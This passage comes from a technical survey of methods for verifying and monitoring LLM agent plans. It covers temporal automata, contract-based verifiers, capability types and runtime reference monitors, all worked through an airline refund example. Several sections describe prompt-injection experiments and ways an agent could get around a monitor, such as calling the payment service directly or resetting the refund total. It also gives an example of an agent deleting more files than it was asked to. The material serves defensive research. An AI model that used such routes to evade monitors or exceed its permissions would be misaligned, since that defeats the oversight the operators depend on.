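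| deploy, deploy, approve | fails | passes | fails |
| approve, deploy, deploy | fails | fails | passes |

The automaton accepts a deployment that nobody approved. A correct automaton for the response property would be worse, because it would reject "approve, deploy", the order the company wants, and accept "deploy, approve".

Agentproof's grammar can't directly express that one event must come before another. It allows negation only in "G !a" (a never happens), so a developer can't write "no deployment until approval", and it has no operators that look back in time. A developer could instead tag every event except deployments and require that tag until the approval. This might work on recorded traces, but the graph search derives a node's events only from its kind and its tools, so the tag would be missing.

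The coverage check fills the gap for human approval, because "every path to this tool passes a human" is a precedence rule. The deletion method also works for other gates, though Agentproof offers it only for human nodes. To check that a flown check comes before every cancellation, a program can delete the flown-check node and see whether cancel is still reachable. An automaton is necessary when the agent must pass the gate again before each action. If every refund needs its own approval, an approval moves the automaton from *unapproved* to *approved*, a refund moves it back, and a refund in *unapproved* is a violation. This catches a plan that pays out repeatedly after one approval, which the coverage check misses.

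Xavier and colleagues report that all 15 policies they wrote for their evaluation fit the seven forms. They concede that this is weak evidence, because they also designed the language and were unlikely to propose policies it couldn't express. The deployment policy points to another problem, which is that a requirement can lose its meaning when it is rewritten to fit the grammar.

### Obligations still open at the end

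In temporal logic on finite traces, usually written LTLf, some automaton states are *final*, and a trace satisfies the rule only if the automaton is in a final state when the trace ends. For "a notice follows every refund", *idle* is final and *waiting* isn't, so a trace that ends after a refund but before the notice violates the rule.

While the agent is still running, a plain yes or no would be misleading. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts for business processes, where every case ends sooner or later. A program can read the verdict off the automaton. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) describes how to label each state according to whether it is final and which kinds of state the automaton can still reach from it:

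| Current state | States still reachable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| final | only final ones | permanently satisfied |
| final | some that are not final | satisfied for now |
| not final | some final ones | violated for now |
| not final | none that are final | permanently violated |

When the airline agent has only looked up R7, both the cancellation rule and the notice rule are "satisfied for now". The flown check makes the cancellation rule permanently satisfied, at least in the version that ignores which reservation the agent checked. The refund changes the notice rule's verdict to "violated for now", and the notice changes it back to "satisfied for now". The notice rule never receives a permanent verdict during the run, because more refunds and notices can always follow. If the run ends while the verdict is "violated for now", the violation becomes final.

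To handle this, the search over pairs should also report a violation whenever it reaches an exit or a dead end, unless the automaton is in a final state. In the plan that goes from refund straight to the end, the search would find the pair (end, waiting) and print the path as a witness.

Some runs never end, so the program also has to look for cycles. There are finitely many pairs, so an endless run must return to a pair it has already visited. If the product contains a reachable cycle on which the automaton stays in *waiting*, the agent could repeat it forever without notifying the customer. A plan that allows unlimited lookups between the refund and the notice has such a cycle. The program will report it even if the real agent never makes more than two lookups, and the developer can remove the report by adding a lookup limit to the plan.

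Agentproof isn't the only tool that drops open obligations. *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a tutorial for the widely used automata library Spot, builds a monitor for the rule that after somebody presses a button, a light stays red until it turns green. The tutorial notes that the monitor also accepts a light that stays red forever, which violates the rule. After any finite part of such a run, the light could still turn green, so a monitor that reports only irreparable violations never reports this one. This is reasonable as long as users know about it.

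### The soundness argument and its price

If a graph passes the check, no real trace can break the rule, because every real trace follows some path through the graph and the search covers every path. Xavier and colleagues state this as a lemma for the search over pairs, and prove similar lemmas for the shape checks. The shape lemmas can be weak. For example, the one for the existence check guarantees only that a graph that passes has a human node somewhere.

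This check depends on the premise that each real trace follows a path through the graph. An edge that the extractor missed would break that premise, and so would a parallel split, because a path follows only one branch. One of the paper's three case studies, a compliance review built with Google's ADK, has three parallel edges.

Nodes with several tools cause another difficulty. Xavier and colleagues define a tool node as emitting one event for each tool it declares. If a node offers both refund and notify, and the automaton reads the two events together, as the printed definition suggests, it treats the refund as already answered and stays in *idle*, even though the real agent might call only the refund tool. Giving each tool its own node avoids this. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, for example by adding an agent to a team. The earlier result then no longer applies,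 and someone has to repeat the check.

The main objection to the method is that it can raise false alarms, because the search also follows paths that no execution can take. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this but haven't measured how often it happens. They propose adding the conditions on edges to the search, which would remove some impossible paths.

For small graphs the objection isn't very damaging. Each alarm comes with a witness, and a developer can read a path of eight steps in a minute and decide whether it is possible. The greater risk is that developers will silence false alarms by excluding individual nodes from the checks, which Agentproof allows. An engineer tired of the alarm about small refunds could exclude the refund node, and the check would then presumably also miss a bypass that a colleague adds a month later. Splitting the tool in two takes more work but keeps the check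 intact.

### How well the checks work in practice

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. They wrote these themselves, modelled on common patterns and known mistakes in the frameworks' own examples and tutorials. Five had structural defects:

- two had dead ends
- one, a brainstorming session in which agents take turns forever, had an unreachable exit
- one had a router whose edges lacked the label "conditional"
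- one had a tool node with no tool.

Ten had no human node at all.

These figures are not rates for deployed systems, because the team deliberately put defects into the collection. Five out of 18 reflects how many it chose to include. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a larger study of public code. The ten workflows without a human node are also hard to interpret, because some do low-risk work that needs no approval. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false positive and arguable cases excluded, which implies three clear hits and six arguable cases. The other eight workflows are not necessarily safe either, since a human node somewhere in the graph may not guard anything.

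In their summary of Agentproof, Dantas and colleagues report that 27% of the workflows had structural defects and 55% failed the human-approval policy, without mentioning that the Agentproof team had planted defects.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes, and real workflows are far smaller. This figure doesn't include the search over pairs, and the largest product in the study had only 24 pairs. The checks took 4 milliseconds on graphs with 1,000 nodes, so a graph five times as large took about 26 times as long. Xavier and colleagues attribute this growth to two checks that scan the edges inefficiently, although the definitions allow linear time.

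To compare the search with testing, the team generated ten random traces for each workflow, 180 in all, and checked the 15 policies on both the traces and the graphs. The graph search found every violation of the forbidden-tool and response rules that the traces revealed. It also found one that the traces missed, in a workflow that could draft an email without a human review afterwards. The random traces had happened to take other branches. This single case, from a collection with planted faults, shows that ten traces can miss a violation but not how often they do. The automaton printed in the paper would report this violation only if the agent could draft a second email before any review, so either the workflow allows that or the software applies a stricter rule than the printed one.

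AgentVerify, another system from 2026, has weaker evidence behind it. It treats the language model as a component that may choose anything and places it inside a finite-state machine, which it checks against temporal rules for memory, tools and human approval. The evaluation used 15 synthetic scenarios. The best-performing version analysed recorded traces after the agent had finished, so the results provide little evidence about checking a plan in advance. Dantas and colleagues list both AgentVerify and Agentproof as preprints without peer review and rate AgentVerify's risk of bias as high.

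*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* provides better evidence about real faults. It collected 861 issue reports from the public trackers of 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs. About a quarter of these were *structural*, meaning the fault is visible in the nodes and edges alone, such as a route to a step that doesn't exist. The rest were *behavioural*. In one behavioural bug, parallel workers write to the same slot of shared state and one result silently overwrites the other. The graph looks normal because the fault depends on how the slot merges simultaneous writes.

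The researchers' analyser, APSIS, adds such details to the graph. On 135 buggy workflows and their repaired versions, it found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its reports were correct. Its behavioural checks caught 46 bugs that the structural ones missed. APSIS also found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows. However, it missed 16% of the known bugs, so it isn't sound, and passing its checks doesn't prove that a workflow is correct.

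These numbers aren't rates for deployed systems either, because people report only the bugs they notice. The researchers also counted a report as a workflow bug only if the fault was visible in the workflow as written, which excluded bugs that no static check could find. Even in this sample, which favours static checking, a checker that examines only nodes and edges can find at most about a quarter of the faults.

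## Checking plans that depend on data

The airline's first two rules depend on data: which reservation the agent checked, what the check found, and how large the refund is. A search over nodes and edges alone can't determine whether a plan follows either rule.

The guarded transition systems that He and colleagues use for Soteria's plans include the missing guards and variables. But a checker can't try every amount a customer might have paid, so it uses formulas to cover all of them at once.

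### Contracts and symbolic states

Every tool in Soteria has a contract, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Suppose the airline's lookup tool guarantees that the amount paid is at least zero, because some customers travel on free vouchers, but the refund tool requires an amount above zero.

The verifier computes a *symbolic state* Σ(s) for each state s of the plan. This is a formula that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have when the agent arrives at s. An edge from s to s′ with guard g contributes this to Σ(s′):

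Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ (the facts that the action adds)

A tool call adds the tool's postcondition, and an assignment such as *half = paid / 2* adds that equation. Where several edges meet, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". For the airline's plan, the result is:

| State | What the verifier knows |
|---|---|
| looked up | paid ≥ 0 |
| flown status checked | paid ≥ 0 |
| cancelled | paid ≥ 0 and flown = false |
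| employee has answered | paid > 500 and flown = false |
| refunded | flown = false, and either 0 ≤ paid ≤ 500, or paid > 500 and approved = true |

These formulas remove the false alarm about a plan that compares the refund with $500 twice. The formula for the impossible path is "paid ≤ 500 and paid > 500", which no amount satisfies, so nothing on that path can count as a violation.

Soteria uses the symbolic states to generate *verification conditions*, formulas that must be true for all values of the variables if the plan is correct. It passes them to Dafny, a program verifier that relies on the Z3 solver. Z3 searches for values that make a condition false. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the condition.

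### Preconditions and progress

For a tool call at state s under guard g, the first verification condition is

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(arguments)

In other words, whatever the agent can know at that point must guarantee the tool's precondition. For a small refund on R7, the condition becomes

(paid ≥ 0 ∧ flown = false) ∧ paid ≤ 500 ⇒ paid > 0

This is false when paid = 0. For a customer with a free voucher, the agent would cancel the reservation and then call the refund tool with an amount the tool doesn't accept. The planner can repair the plan by adding a third branch that goes straight to the notice when there is nothing to refund.

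Soteria also checks that the plan can always move forward. Σ(s) must be satisfiable at every state before the end, since otherwise the plan contains a step that can never run. And at every state with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must be true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

Suppose the planner writes "paid < 500" as the condition for refunding directly and "paid > 500" as the condition for asking the employee. The check fails because at exactly $500 the agent could neither pay nor ask. Since Soteria's plans have no cycles, every run of a plan that passes also finishes, as long as each tool call returns.

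A precondition can refer only to the arguments of its own call, so it can't enforce the rule about approval. If the airline added an argument *approved* to its refund tool and required it to be true for large amounts, a plan could pass the constant "true" without asking anybody. To prevent this, the verifier needs a record of earlier calls.

### Checking the rules against a log of calls

He and colleagues add such a record to the proof. It exists only during verification, so they call it *ghost state*. It contains a step counter, a log for each tool that some rule mentions, and a map that records where each variable's value came from. Every log entry stores the step number, the arguments and the result of one call. The cancellation rule then reads:

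for every cancel call c there is a flown check k with k.step < c.step, k.rid = c.rid and k.result = "not flown"

Soteria places this formula at every state where the plan can end, and Dafny has to prove it for every path that leads there.

He et al. describe a plan that breaks the rule. The agent may cancel a reservation only within 24 hours of booking, so the plan looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if there are at most 24. Otherwise it halts. The guards cover every case, so the plan can't get stuck. But on the path where the agent cancels, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so no k exists and the formula is false. On the other path, the cancellation log is empty, so the formula is trivially true. Dafny reports the error, and Soteria sends the planner the rule that the plan breaks.

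Adding a flown check somewhere isn't enough to repair the plan. The last two columns compare a search that sees only the order of calls with the check over the log:

| What the plan does | Order only | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| cancels R7 without any check | fails | fails, because the log has no flown check |
| cancels R7, then checks it | fails | fails, because the check has a later step number |
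| checks R8, then cancels R7 | passes | fails, because the reservations differ |
| checks R7, then cancels whatever the answer | passes | fails, because the answer may be "flown" |
| checks R7, then cancels only if "not flown" | passes | passes |

The same method handles obligations still unmet when the plan ends. "A notice follows every refund" becomes "for every refund r there is a notice n with r.step < n.step". A plan that stops right after the refund fails this check, although the automaton printed for Agentproof would accept it. One rule in the Soteria study has the same form and requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The proof covers only runs that reach the end of the plan, so a crash between the refund and the notice can still leave the customer uninformed.

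The map of where values came from makes it possible to check rules such as "the refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation". If the plan sets *half = paid / 2*, *half* inherits the label "lookup" from *paid*. If the plan sets *half = 310*, *half* has no label, so refunding that amount breaks the rule even if $310 is correct.

The labels are coarse because they name the tool, not the individual call. Suppose a plan looks up both R7 and R8, then refunds R7 with the amount paid for R8. The amount has the label "lookup", and the log contains a lookup of R7, so the plan passes under the published encoding. A plan that refunds twice the amount paid would also pass. Checking that the refund equals the amount in the logged result of the R7 lookup would catch both mistakes. The team's 24 rules for its airline tasks express their data dependencies through such comparisons, and none uses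 the labels.

Even with exact comparisons, a formula can be weaker than the rule it stands for. The airline in those tasks owes $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula printed for this rule accepts either amount whether the flight was cancelled or delayed, so a plan that pays $100 for a delay would satisfy it.

### How often plans pass

A language model writes Soteria's plans, and many of them fail at first. After each failure, the model gets the diagnostic and tries again, up to eight times. He and colleagues measured how often this succeeds with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, where the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. They compared a planner that could call ready-made sub-plans with one that had to write out everything itself:

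| | With sub-plans | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Planning turns | 68 | 60 |
| Verified at the first attempt | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| Verified within the retry limit | 65 (95.6%) | 38 (63.3%) |

Sub-plans help because the verifier treats each one as a tool with a contract. The cancellation sub-plan has already passed its own check, so a plan that uses it only has to establish the sub-plan's precondition and can then assume its postcondition. The errors that remained with sub-plans were also easier to fix, since they were mostly syntax and compilation errors. Without sub-plans, the same rule violations tended to persist from one attempt to the next because fixing them meant redesigning the plan.

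The difference is large, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks, and the two groups contain different numbers of turns, so they aren't matched pairs. The library also limits what the verifier can prove, because when a plan calls a sub-plan, the verifier can rely only on the sub-plan's contract. For example, if the refund sub-plan's contract doesn't specify how much it paid out, the verifier can't prove that two refunds total less than the customer paid.

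When the retries run out, Soteria goes ahead with the plan that passed the most checks and relies on its runtime monitor for the rest. An agent running on Soteria may therefore follow a plan that has not been fully verified.

When a plan lets a language model choose flights, it can require that every chosen flight have enough seats. Dafny's proof assumes that the model's answer meets this condition, and Soteria checks the answer during execution and queries the model again if it doesn't. The proof doesn't guarantee anything else about the answer, such as whether the customer would like the flights.

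### Loops, timeouts and undecidable programs

Soteria rejects plans with cycles because it builds each symbolic state from the states before it. In a loop, the first state also comes after the last one, so its formula would depend on itself. The verifier could follow the loop a fixed number of times, but it would never finish if the number of rounds had no limit.

Program verifiers usually handle loops with a *loop invariant*, a condition that takes the place of the unknown symbolic state. Somebody has to propose the invariant, and the verifier then proves three things:

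- The invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop.
- If it holds before a round, it holds after that round.
- When the program leaves the loop, the invariant implies what the rest of the program needs.

Suppose R7 covers several tickets, and the agent refunds them one by one and keeps a running total. The airline wants to prove that the total never exceeds the amount paid. The obvious invariant is "total ≤ paid", but it fails the second proof. If the customer paid $620 and the total is $600, the invariant holds, yet a further ticket for $100 would break it. This can't happen in reality, because the ticket prices add up to $620, but the invariant doesn't contain that fact. A stronger one does:

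total + (prices not yet refunded) = paid

The total starts at zero, so the equation holds at the start if the lookup guarantees that the prices add up to the amount paid. Each refund moves one price from the second term to the first, which leaves the sum unchanged. Since no price is negative, the total cannot exceed the amount paid.

Finding the right invariant can take ingenuity, and no method finds one for every loop. A language model could propose an invariant along with its plan. The airline wouldn't need to trust the proposal, because a false invariant fails one of the three proofs. A false invariant would mean another attempt, but it couldn't lead the airline to accept a bad plan.

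No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever cancels a reservation without a flown check. If a program makes no cancellations and we add a last line that cancels R7 unchecked, the new program breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes. A checker that could always detect the violation could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. As a result, a sound checker for a full programming language must reject some harmless programs or sometimes fail to give an answer.

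This argument doesn't apply to plans without loops, but their formulas can still be too hard to solve. A condition may contain quantifiers, operations on text or products of several variables, and for some classes of such formulas no algorithm always finds the answer. For others, an algorithm exists but may take too long. He et al. stop the solver after ten seconds per state and acknowledge that verification may not finish. A timeout doesn't show that the plan is wrong, but a checker that accepted plans after a timeout would no longer be sound. It therefore has to treat the condition as unproved, which may raise a false alarm.

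### Submitting a program for verification

Meijer wants the agent to supply a proof that its workflow is safe. The user can then check the proof, which is comparatively easy even when finding it is hard, without having to trust the model that produced it.

Meijer's email assistant writes its workflow before it reads any mail, so a hostile message can't add a step to the workflow. An attacker could still put instructions into the description of a tool, and the model might then write a workflow that leaks the mail. Meijer's remedy is a data-flow rule that nothing from fetched mail may end up in the body of a message to an address outside the company. Existing code analysis tools, such as CodeQL, can search the workflow for a path that breaks this rule.

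He turns to contracts and verifiers such as Dafny to check properties of the result. In his example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the workflow's postcondition is that the two files are gone. The model writes a workflow that deletes *\*.txt*, every text file in the folder. This satisfies the postcondition, and the contract allows the extra deletions because it has no *frame condition*, which would state what must stay the same.

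Meijer adds a frame condition to the deletion tool, which says that files that don't match the given pattern remain as they were. He concludes that the bad workflow now fails verification, but with the contracts as printed it would still pass. It deletes only text files, as the tool's frame condition allows, and the workflow's postcondition requires only that foo.txt and bar.txt be gone. The workflow also needs a frame condition, which says that every other file remains. The verifier then rejects the mass deletion, and the tool's frame condition lets it prove that deleting the two files one by one is correct. The airline's contracts have the same weakness if the postcondition of a cancellation plan is only "R7 is cancelled", because a plan that cancels all the customer's reservations satisfies it.

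Meijer concedes that nobody has formally measured how writing a whole workflow in advance affects an agent's usefulness, although he sees signs that it improves reasoning. A complete plan needs a branch for every answer that matters. This is manageable for a cancellation but harder for finding out why a payment failed, where each answer determines the next question.

### Types that restrict what a program can do

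Proofs about contracts need formal rules, a solver and often loop invariants. Many programmers already use a simpler verifier, the type checker in their compiler. It proves less, but it handles loops without needing invariants and normally finishes within seconds.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use types to control where an agent's data can go. In their system, TACIT, the agent acts by submitting programs in Scala. To write a file or send data over the network, a program must hold a *capability*, a value that it can't create itself. Each function's type lists the capabilities the function can use. A function with an empty list is *pure*, meaning it can calculate a result but can't write, send or print anything.

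TACIT puts confidential data in a container that accepts only pure functions. Suppose the airline's agent has to summarize complaints that contain medical details. It can submit a program that passes the wrapped text to a separate, trusted language model and gets back a wrapped summary. If the program also contains code to email the text, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. The summary appears on the employee's screen, but the agent sees only a placeholder.

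Odersky and colleagues assume that the model writing the programs may be working for the attacker, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. They must still trust the compiler, the library of capabilities, the system that runs the programs, and the second language model. The guarantee doesn't cover timing leaks or outside programs that the agent is allowed to start.

In a test of the system, agents worked on a software project with a folder of secrets. Each of 12 ordinary tasks came with 10 different injected attacks, and in another 11 tasks the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the container in place, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything in 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Injected attacks caused only three of these leaks, all in MiniMax's 120 injection trials, and the other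 leaks came from the user's own requests. The experiment therefore shows little difference for injections alone. The type system is a stronger argument for the method because it also covers attacks that the experiment didn't include.

Writing typed programs instead of calling tools in the usual way did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs. On a set of programming tasks, MiniMax scored slightly lower with them, at 41.7% against 43.3%.

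However, the types in that study don't enforce the airline's rules. The cancellation function accepts any text as a reservation number, so the compiler accepts a program that cancels reservation R7 without checking whether it has been flown.

*LACUNA*, from the same research group, applies these types to programs that a language model completes while they run. The compiler accepts or rejects each generated piece as a whole, so if the first line subtracts $50 from a balance and the second has a type error, the balance doesn't change. An accepted piece can still fail halfway, for example if a tool returns an error.

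The evidence on usefulness is less favourable here. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, while ordinary tool calling solved 90.0%. The paper's abstract calls this "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 points. With a weaker model, the compiler rejected 89% of the generated code on one group of tasks, and most turns made no progress.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with injected instructions, 8 of 1,898 attacks on LACUNA succeeded, compared with one for TACIT. According to the paper, types can't stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a permission that the task requires. For example, an agent that has permission to send money to pay a bill could use the same permission to send money to someone else.

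### Types that record an earlier check

Types can express some of the airline's rules if the programmer designs them for that purpose. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows how, using an agent that builds bibliographies. Every entry must come from the database DBLP, so that the agent can't invent papers. The function that fetches an entry returns it as a value of type *Trusted*, and the function that writes to the file accepts only such values. Code outside the library can't create them. The agent's program can sort and filter entries, but it doesn't compile if it writes an invented one. A second type lists the permitted effects, so the agent can't bypass the library by writing to the file directly.

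The airline's cancel function could likewise require a value that only a successful flown check returns. If the function also reads the reservation number from that value, a program that checks R8 can cancel only R8. For large refunds, the employee's approval could be a similar value that contains the reservation and the amount.

Ordinary types don't prevent a program from using the same approval twice. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding *linear types*, which let a program use a value only once, as a future extension that could provide one-time authorizations. Ordinary types also don't require anything to happen later, so the notice after a refund would need another mechanism.

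Their approach also differs from Meijer's in when the agent writes its program. A generated program can call the language model again and pass it the results so far. The model then writes another program, which must satisfy the same type or a stricter one. The agent can therefore adapt to what it reads while the restrictions still hold.

Some of the protection works only at runtime. Zhou and colleagues enforce rules about information flow with an existing Haskell library called LIO, which keeps a label for everything the program has read so far. If the program reads an untrusted web page and then tries to write to a destination that requires trusted data, LIO stops it with an error. By then, the program has passed the type checker and may already have carried out earlier steps.

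Four recent models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks in a simulated Slack workspace, even without these rules. To get a harder test, the team made the attacks succeed on purpose. Whenever a part of the agent received text with an injected instruction, it got that text as its only task. Each model went through 735 trials with the rules and 735 without:

| Model | Successful attacks without the rules | Tasks completed without the rules | Tasks completed with the rules |
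|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 310 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 275 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 114 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 195 | 494 | 294 |

No attack succeeded with the rules in place. AgentDojo's scoring flagged 29 runs, but the team reviewed them by hand and attributed them to a scoring error. The share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 44%, because the rules also stopped legitimate actions. That is a large loss for agents that rarely fall for attacks. It may be acceptable if a person can approve blocked actions, which Zhou and colleagues mention as a possible use.

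### Assuming that each model call succeeds

Many steps in an agent's workflow are instructions in plain language, such as "read the complaint and decide what the customer wants". No verifier can prove that a language model will carry them out correctly. In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that it will, and check the rest of the workflow. They use Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematical proofs, and divide the work into three layers.

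The first layer checks the structure of the graph, including whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written. The second layer gives every step a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model derives from the step's instructions. Lean then checks that the earlier steps establish each precondition. It can find, for example, that a step needs a field called "amount" which no earlier step produces. This layer depends on an assumption called *LLMExec*:

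if a step's precondition holds, the language model can carry out the step so that its postcondition holds

The assumption that a model can meet each postcondition is strong, and it covers the part of an agent that people worry about most. Even if a model met each postcondition 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, a 20-step workflow would finish without an error in only about 82% of runs. The word "can" weakens the result further, because read literally it means only that a good outcome is possible. Some conditions also have no formal definition. Lean treats a condition such as "the summary is fair" as little more than a label, and a language model judges fairness later.

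The third layer examines a recorded run to see whether the assumption held. Lean evaluates the conditions that have a formal definition, ordinary programs check others, such as whether a web address works, and a language model judges the rest. This layer can identify a step that broke its postcondition. The agent has already acted by then, so it is useful for repairing a workflow but doesn't prevent harm.

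Wang and colleagues had a language model write several workflows for the same kind of task, then compared the results of those that passed the second layer with those that failed. On 50 difficult programming problems and 100 questions about AI papers, the workflows that passed did 11.94% better on average across five models. This suggests that the check detects something relevant, but it doesn't show that fixing the reported errors improves results, because workflows with consistent conditions may also have clearer instructions.

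A second experiment comes closer to answering that question. A language model revised workflows that had passed the check but failed on a particular problem, using the third layer's report on which step went wrong. Results on the programming problems improved by another 7.47% on average. But each revised workflow ran again on the same problem, and the model could also use the results of that problem's software tests, so the formal report is only one possible source of the gain.

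## What a runtime invariant guarantees

Lean4Agent's third layer finds a broken condition only after the agent has acted. A runtime monitor checks each call before the tool runs, so it can prevent the violation. If the monitor maintains an invariant, the airline gets a guarantee about every future run, whatever the language model does. The proof is short, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in ordinary software.

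### Why an invariant always holds

An invariant has to hold in every state the system can reach, including states that no run has reached so far. Logs can therefore suggest an invariant, but establishing one takes a proof. Suppose the airline's logs cover 10,000 conversations, and the agent never refunded more than the customer had paid. That may be true only because no customer asked for the same refund twice. The same logs may show that no refund exceeded $2,400, but if the only reason is that nobody bought a more expensive ticket, the next customer can end that pattern.

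The proof is Alpern and Schneider's invariance argument, written as a two-part induction. I(s) means that the condition holds in state s, and s → s′ means that a permitted action can lead from s to s′.

- Start: I(s₀) is true for every starting state s₀.
- Step: whenever I(s) is true and s → s′, I(s′) is also true.

The first part shows that the condition holds after zero actions. The second part shows that if it holds after n actions, it also holds after n + 1. It therefore holds after any number of actions.

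For rule 4, suppose a customer paid $800, and let T be the total refunded so far. The condition is T ≤ 800, and the monitor permits a refund of amount a only if T + a ≤ 800. At the start, T is 0. A permitted refund changes T to T + a, which the monitor has just found to be at most 800. The other tools don't change T. So the cap holds after every step, for example in this run:

| Proposed refund | Total if paid | Monitor's decision | T afterwards |
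|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | permit | $300 |
| $400 | $700 | permit | $700 |
| $200 | $900 | block | $700 |
| $100 | $800 | permit | $800 |
| $1 | $801 | block | $800 |

This proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so T can't exceed $800 even if an attacker takes complete control of the model through a prompt injection and chooses the amounts and the timing. But the invariant would also hold if the agent refunded the full $800 to a customer who was owed nothing.

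The second part of the proof has to cover every action that affects the condition, including actions by other parties. Suppose a customer paid $800 and the agent has refunded $600. If the customer's bank then reverses $300 of the original payment, the customer has paid only $500, so the total refunded exceeds the amount paid even though the agent took no further action. The airline would have to define the cap by the original payment, or accept that its monitor can't maintain the rule.

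### Two refunds at the same moment

Suppose the agent has already refunded $400 of the $800, and two requests for another $400 arrive together. The customer may have used the chat and the phone line at once, or the model may have issued two calls in one turn.

| Moment | Request A | Request B | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads T = $400 | | $400 |
| 2 | | reads T = $400 | $400 |
| 3 | passes, since 400 + 400 ≤ 800 | | $400 |
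| 4 | | passes, since 400 + 400 ≤ 800 | $400 |
| 5 | pays $400 | | $800 |
| 6 | | pays $400 | $1,200 |

Both checks were correct for the number they used, but the customer has received $1,200 in refunds for an $800 ticket. The airline's records may not show the overpayment. If each request finishes by setting the total to 400 + 400, the recorded total ends at $800, which satisfies the invariant even though the actual refunds exceed the ticket price.

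The induction treats the check and the refund as a single step, but here another request could act between them. The proof therefore requires the check and refund to be *atomic*, meaning that nothing else can change the total between the two. The airline could lock the reservation while it handles a refund. Alternatively, it could reserve the money first and maintain the invariant refunded + reserved ≤ 800 instead. Request A reserves $400 in one indivisible database operation, which brings the sum to $800. Request B would bring it to $1,200, so the database rejects it before any money moves.

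The monitor also needs a correct record of the state. If the payment service doesn't respond in time, the monitor can't determine whether the $400 was paid. Releasing the reservation would let the agent pay again, so the safe choice is to keep it until the service confirms whether the payment went through, even if that delays a legitimate refund. Refunds that employees make through another system have to count towards the same total.

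Published work on monitors tends to assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that no other process modifies the data behind the tools. Two agents working on the same reservation would break that assumption.

### Complete mediation

A monitor can enforce the cap only if every refund passes through it. Security engineers have called such a component a *reference monitor* since Anderson described one in 1972. According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a reference monitor intercepts every event relevant to the policy, blocks any that would violate it, and is protected from tampering.

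An agent can easily have a way around the check. Suppose the airline's agent also has a tool that runs shell commands, and the password for the payment service is in a configuration file. The agent can then contact the payment service directly, and the check on the refund tool never runs. If the agent can write to the database that stores T, it can also reset the total to zero and get another $800 through the monitor. One way to keep the agent from contacting the payment service directly is to give the password only to the monitor, so that the service rejects requests from anywhere else.

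Some routes around the monitor go through the operating system beneath it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives the example of Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had existed for nearly a decade.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all these premises can't enforce every rule. Schneider worked out the limits for the simplest kind of monitor in *Enforceable Security Policies*. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes his model as a monitor that observes the execution, has no information about its future, and can intervene only by aborting it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

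This follows from Alpern and Schneider's definitions. When a monitor aborts a run, it has observed only a finite beginning, and some continuation might still have satisfied the rule. To avoid ever stopping a good run, the monitor must wait until no continuation can repair the violation. Every violation of a safety property reaches such a point by definition, but a violation of a liveness property may not, so the monitor would have to let that run continue.

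A runtime monitor can't enforce a rule that compares different runs, because it checks only the current one. Suppose the airline requires that refund decisions not depend on a customer's nationality. No single trace can show a violation, since the rule compares what happened to one customer with what would have happened to another.

Even a safety property may be unenforceable, because the monitor has to compute whether an action would violate it. "Never start a script that would run forever" is a safety property, since the bad event is the call that starts the script. But Turing's result on the halting problem means that no monitor can predict, for every script, whether it would run forever. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrects problems in earlier work and gives a better account of what monitors can enforce.

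Another limit is that a monitor can observe some events but can't prevent them, such as the bank's reversal of a payment or the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, built this distinction into the theory. The rule "a notice must go out within 24 hours of a refund" is a safety property because it has a deadline, but the airline can't enforce it by blocking calls, since that doesn't stop time from passing. If the deadline is two calls instead of 24 hours, the monitor can block any second call that isn't a notice. The agent could respond by making no further calls, but it couldn't continue with other work until it sent the notice.

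### Monitors that change what the agent does

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can do more than abort. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which applies such monitors to industrial control systems, describes their hierarchy of four types:

| Type | What it can do | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | end the run | ends the conversation when the agent proposes an unapproved $620 refund |
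| Suppression automaton | drop a call and continue | drops the refund, and the agent carries on |
| Insertion automaton | add a call | runs a flown check before a cancellation that lacks one |
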